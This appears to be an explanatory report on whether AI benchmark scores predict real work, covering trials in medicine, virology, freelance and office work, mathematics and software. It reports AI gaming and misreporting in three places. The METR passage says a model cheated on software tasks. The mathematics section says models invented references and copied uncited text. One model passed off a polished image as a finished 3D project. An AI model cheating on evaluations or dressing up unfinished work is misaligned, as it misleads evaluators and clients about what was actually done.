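A score of 81% would look like solid competence in pharmacy, even though the model lacks a skill that every pharmacist needs. Few human candidates would score that high without the skill, so the exam's makers have little reason to guard against it. An evaluator who reported the two skills separately would see the gap immediately.

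Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied a related idea to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, quantitative reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, and had GPT-4o rate the questions on them. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They found that one logical reasoning benchmark, made up of civil service exam questions, also demanded a good deal of specialist knowledge, so a low score on it could mean poor logic or missing facts.

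Ratings like these avoid part of the invariance problem because they don't require people and models to find the same questions hard. But people wrote the scales, largely with human abilities in mind, and a language model applied them. If a question is hard for models for a reason that no scale covers, the evaluator will wrongly attribute the errors to one of the listed abilities.

Jo and Wilson raise a further difficulty for all such methods. Psychologists generally assume that any variation their statistical model doesn't explain is random noise. But a language model's performance also shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the text that comes before the question and the settings of the run. Most benchmarks have only one wording per question, so an evaluator can't tell a missing skill from a phrase that happens to mislead the model. Testing each question in several natural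 wordings would help separate the two, though each run would need several times as much computation.

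## Whether exam scores predict real work

The most direct way to test claim D is to have a model do the work, or help a person do it, and measure the result. Researchers have done this in medicine, biology, office and freelance work, mathematics and programming, often with models that had outscored specialists on a test in the same field. The model helped considerably in some trials and made no measurable difference in others.

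When a model does well on the exam but badly at the work, there are three likely explanations. The model may lack a skill that the exam doesn't test, such as recognizing that a drawing looks amateurish. The people using the model may fail to get answers it could have given, for example because they forget to mention a symptom. Or the work may take far longer than any exam question, so errors have more time to build up. These problems need different remedies. A better interface could help a user who forgets symptoms, but it wouldn't give the model a skill it lacks.

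### Medicine

#### Members of the public

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) describes a randomized trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man getting a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

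When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and close to half of them named a relevant condition.

The researchers could see from the conversations where the information was lost. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of them, well below the 95% they managed with the full scenario, and users had often left out details that mattered. About half of the correct suggestions then never made it into the user's final answer. A model typically mentioned two or more conditions, many of them wrong, and the user had to decide which to believe. In round numbers,

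0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.33.

The first factor is how often the model is right with full information, the second is the share of that success that remains when the user describes the case incompletely, and the third is the share that remains after the user picks an answer. The calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores people who thought of the right condition without the model's help, but it suggests that most of the loss came from how people used the models. For the course of action, however, the models chose correctly only a little more than half the time even with the full scenario, so users were also getting mediocre advice.

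Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, so a company that tested its product only on them would have missed much of the problem. Later benchmarks have made such conversations harder. *MedDialBench* (2026), for example, varies how difficult the patient is. That is probably an improvement, but someone still has to check whether scores with difficult simulated patients predict results with real ones.

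Newer models replaced all three long ago. A newer model that asked good follow-up questions might get users to supply much of what they leave out. The participants were also imagining their illnesses, and it's hard to say whether people describe real symptoms better or worse.

#### Doctors

Doctors don't always benefit from a model's suggestions, even though they should find them easier to judge. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors work through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

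A year later, the same group found a clearer benefit in a trial where 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and further care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it. Both trials used written cases and a marking scheme, so they are more like exams than clinical work.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without a GPT-4o tool over 39,849 patient visits at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

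GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Oxford trial, where it didn't help. Penda had different users, and they received the model's advice in a different way. Its tool read clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them when something looked wrong, so they didn't have to decide when to consult it or what to tell it. Penda also coached its clinicians to act on the alerts. The contrast fits the explanation that people often fail to get the useful information a model can provide, and it suggests that good design can fix part of the problem.

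These studies compare decisions made with and without the model, as Jabbour and colleagues recommend. For hospitals that aren't ready for a trial, the same white paper describes "shadowing studies", in which staff can evaluate the model's output but nobody acts on it.

### Biology

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in laboratory work. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a recent language model, reports a similar human score of 21.1% on the questions without images.

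Those expert scores look strangely low because each VCT question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every true one and no false ones. If a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others, their chance of getting the question right is p⁵. An expert who judges 74% of the statements correctly would score 22%, and a model that judges 85% correctly would score 44%. So a model with double the experts' score may know only moderately more than they do.

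Scores like these worried people who study biological weapons, because a model that outperforms virologists might help amateurs do work that now requires a virologist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory to complete five tasks without guidance. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters on these topics switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

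The main outcome was whether a person completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher rate.

The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the planners had assumed, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

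Other measures were more favorable to the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

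#### Why the test and the trial disagree

Some of the gap probably comes from the users. Specialists write the VCT's questions in technical language and include everything needed to answer them. A novice doesn't know which details matter and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the version of the VCT that the Beam report describes, 172 of the 279 questions include an image, yet 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image.

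People who used the models more didn't do better, at least on the task with enough successes to check. This may mean the explanation above is incomplete, but people who are struggling tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit from heavier use.

The models also lacked some of the necessary skills. On one task they often gave incorrect details. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but requested the right ones no more often than participants without models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do a delicate procedure teaches things that are hard to put into words, and a text-based test doesn't measure whether a model can teach them.

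Hong and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes. Their trial ended in August 2025, and most of it took place before GPT-5 came out, so all the models in it are now superseded. They warn against using the result to estimate the worst that newer models could do.

### Paid work

Two benchmarks released in autumn 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, measure paid work directly. In the first results, the best model on GDPval matched or beat professionals on nearly half of the tasks, but the best on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the projects.

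#### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. A typical task might be to prepare a price quotation in a spreadsheet, and on average a task takes an expert seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, though they can sometimes guess from the style.

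In the first results, experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Two experts comparing the same work agreed 71% of the time, so the figure depends a good deal on judgement. By February 2026 the best score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro (Brand and Burnham, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). OpenAI has since moved to a second version with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), but that doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

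GDPval leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. The instructions contain everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask the client a question. When OpenAI removed some context from the instructions, performance fell.

#### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also produced Humanity's Last Exam, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, and a typical project cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is accepted.

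| Date | Best automation rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 4% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the ranking. With 240 projects, the 95% interval is about six points either way, so the rise since July is far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. According to the article, the 41% applies to these projects and not to all remote work, because the index leaves out client conversations and jobs that last for months.

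Better tools and more time explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had a one-hour time limit and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a July setup with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that critiques the work until it approves the result or the money runs out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% with an improved setup already in place, so better models must account for much of the progress since then.

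#### Why the two scores differ

The February 2026 figures of 74% and 4% both count work at least as good as the professional's, so the gap between them doesn't come from different definitions of success. Length probably doesn't explain it either, although the average freelance project took a person four times as long as the average GDPval task. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people, the models did no worse on the longer ones. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, and finished in minutes some jobs that took people a long time.

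The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suits language models, whereas most freelance projects in the index call for visual or audio work. A model may be able to state the rules of good design and still fail to detect that a ring it designed looks clumsy. Detecting such flaws is the clearest example of a skill that exams leave out. But different kinds of work take different amounts of time, so longer projects might still prove harder than shorter ones of the same kind.

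Grading real work is also difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until it agreed with human evaluators. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, whereas people had given it 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but not for deciding whether a client would accept the work.

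#### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI, which produced FrontierMath, tested models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning a research project. The models have to find the relevant context themselves, as an employee would. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A later round included their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest combined benchmark scores Epoch has recorded. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

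One small research institute does not represent the whole economy, and its staff both designed the tasks and set the standard. But they know the work very well and would notice flaws that an outside evaluator with a fixed amount of time might miss.

### Research mathematics

Mathematics allows a fairly clean comparison because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. In June 2026, a project called First Proof published the results of a test with ten research problems. Ten mathematicians each contributed a problem they had solved in their own work but not yet published, so no solution was available in print or online. Anonymous specialists refereed the answers. Sina News's *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (2026), summarizing a report in the journal Nature, describes the outcome.

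Four systems took part. The best came from ETH Zurich and solved six of the ten problems. It used a panel of three chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, came second, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro third and a Princeton team fourth. The organizers accepted only publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia, a Google system for mathematics.

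The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 had scored about 75% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Six out of ten is not clearly worse, since the 95% interval for so few problems runs from roughly 30% to 80%. The types of error are more informative than the total. On some unsolved problems, the models never found the clever idea the mathematician had used. On others, they had the right approach but didn't work out all the details. They also invented references, and some copied passages from published papers without citing them. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so it would not penalize any of this if the answer was right.

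Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped run the project, thought the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature, and not necessarily the hardest. If she is right, a model's success depends partly on how much similar work others have published, as it did with the quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This check makes logical errors very unlikely, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

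If a substantial share of the manuscripts hold up, the model can clearly do some of the work of a research mathematician, which no exam score could have established. But 722 is a count of results, not a success rate, so comparing it with six out of ten would require knowing how many problems the model attempted and who chose them.

### Evidence that scores do predict

These gaps are between a model's exam score and the level of its work. The evidence is more favorable to benchmarks on whether the model with the higher score also does better work.

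In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the best scores on the Remote Labor Index and on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It also ranked well above GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, though more for isolated tasks than for whole jobs.

Higher combined scores on more academic benchmarks also seem to go with better results on real work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch's Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra also led on the Remote Labor Index, with 20.8% to Fable 5.1's 17.9%, but that gap is only seven projects, so this pair is weak evidence on its own. Fable 5.2 is stronger evidence, because it is one of the two models at the top of Epoch's index and completed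 about twice as many projects as any other model in the November ranking.

As with multi-step arithmetic problems, a gradual improvement in ability can produce a jump of that size. If a client rejects any project that misses even one of 20 requirements, a model that meets each with probability 0.83 would complete about 2.4% of projects, and one that meets each with probability 0.957 would complete about 41%. This may also be why Epoch's models could meet 65% of the requirements and still fall short of the standard for an employee.

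In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well AI performed over 6,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. The ratings showed models mostly improving gradually and across many tasks at once, with few abrupt jumps in narrow areas. We would expect this pattern if a general score tracked usefulness in many jobs. But the tasks were all text-based and suitable for a language model, so the finding doesn't extend to work such as ring design.

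#### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured how long a task can be before a model is likely to fail. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, which METR calls its time horizon.

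A model with a two-hour horizon still fails some tasks shorter than two hours. In METR's first study, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

Models with higher combined benchmark scores tend to have longer time horizons, meaning they can handle longer software tasks. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch's index rose from about 126 to 150, while the horizon in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes. The horizon thus doubled nearly six times, or about once for every four points on the index. Someone who knew only a model's benchmark results could therefore make a reasonable guess at its time horizon.

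This correlation, like those between benchmarks, looks stronger than it is because the models range from very weak to very strong. A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and a difference of one or two points on the index is little help there.

METR's figures also have problems. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that limit. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. When a model cheats, its horizon can depend heavily on whether METR counts the cheating as success or failure. Success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as tasks get longer, so a horizon measured on software tasks may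 not apply to other kinds of work.

Even in software, a model's ability to finish a task alone is different from its ability to help someone who already knows the job. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster. The models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now far out of date.

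METR started a second round with newer tools. In February 2026, it reported that programmers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval included no effect. Rising benchmark scores would suggest a change in that direction. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI.
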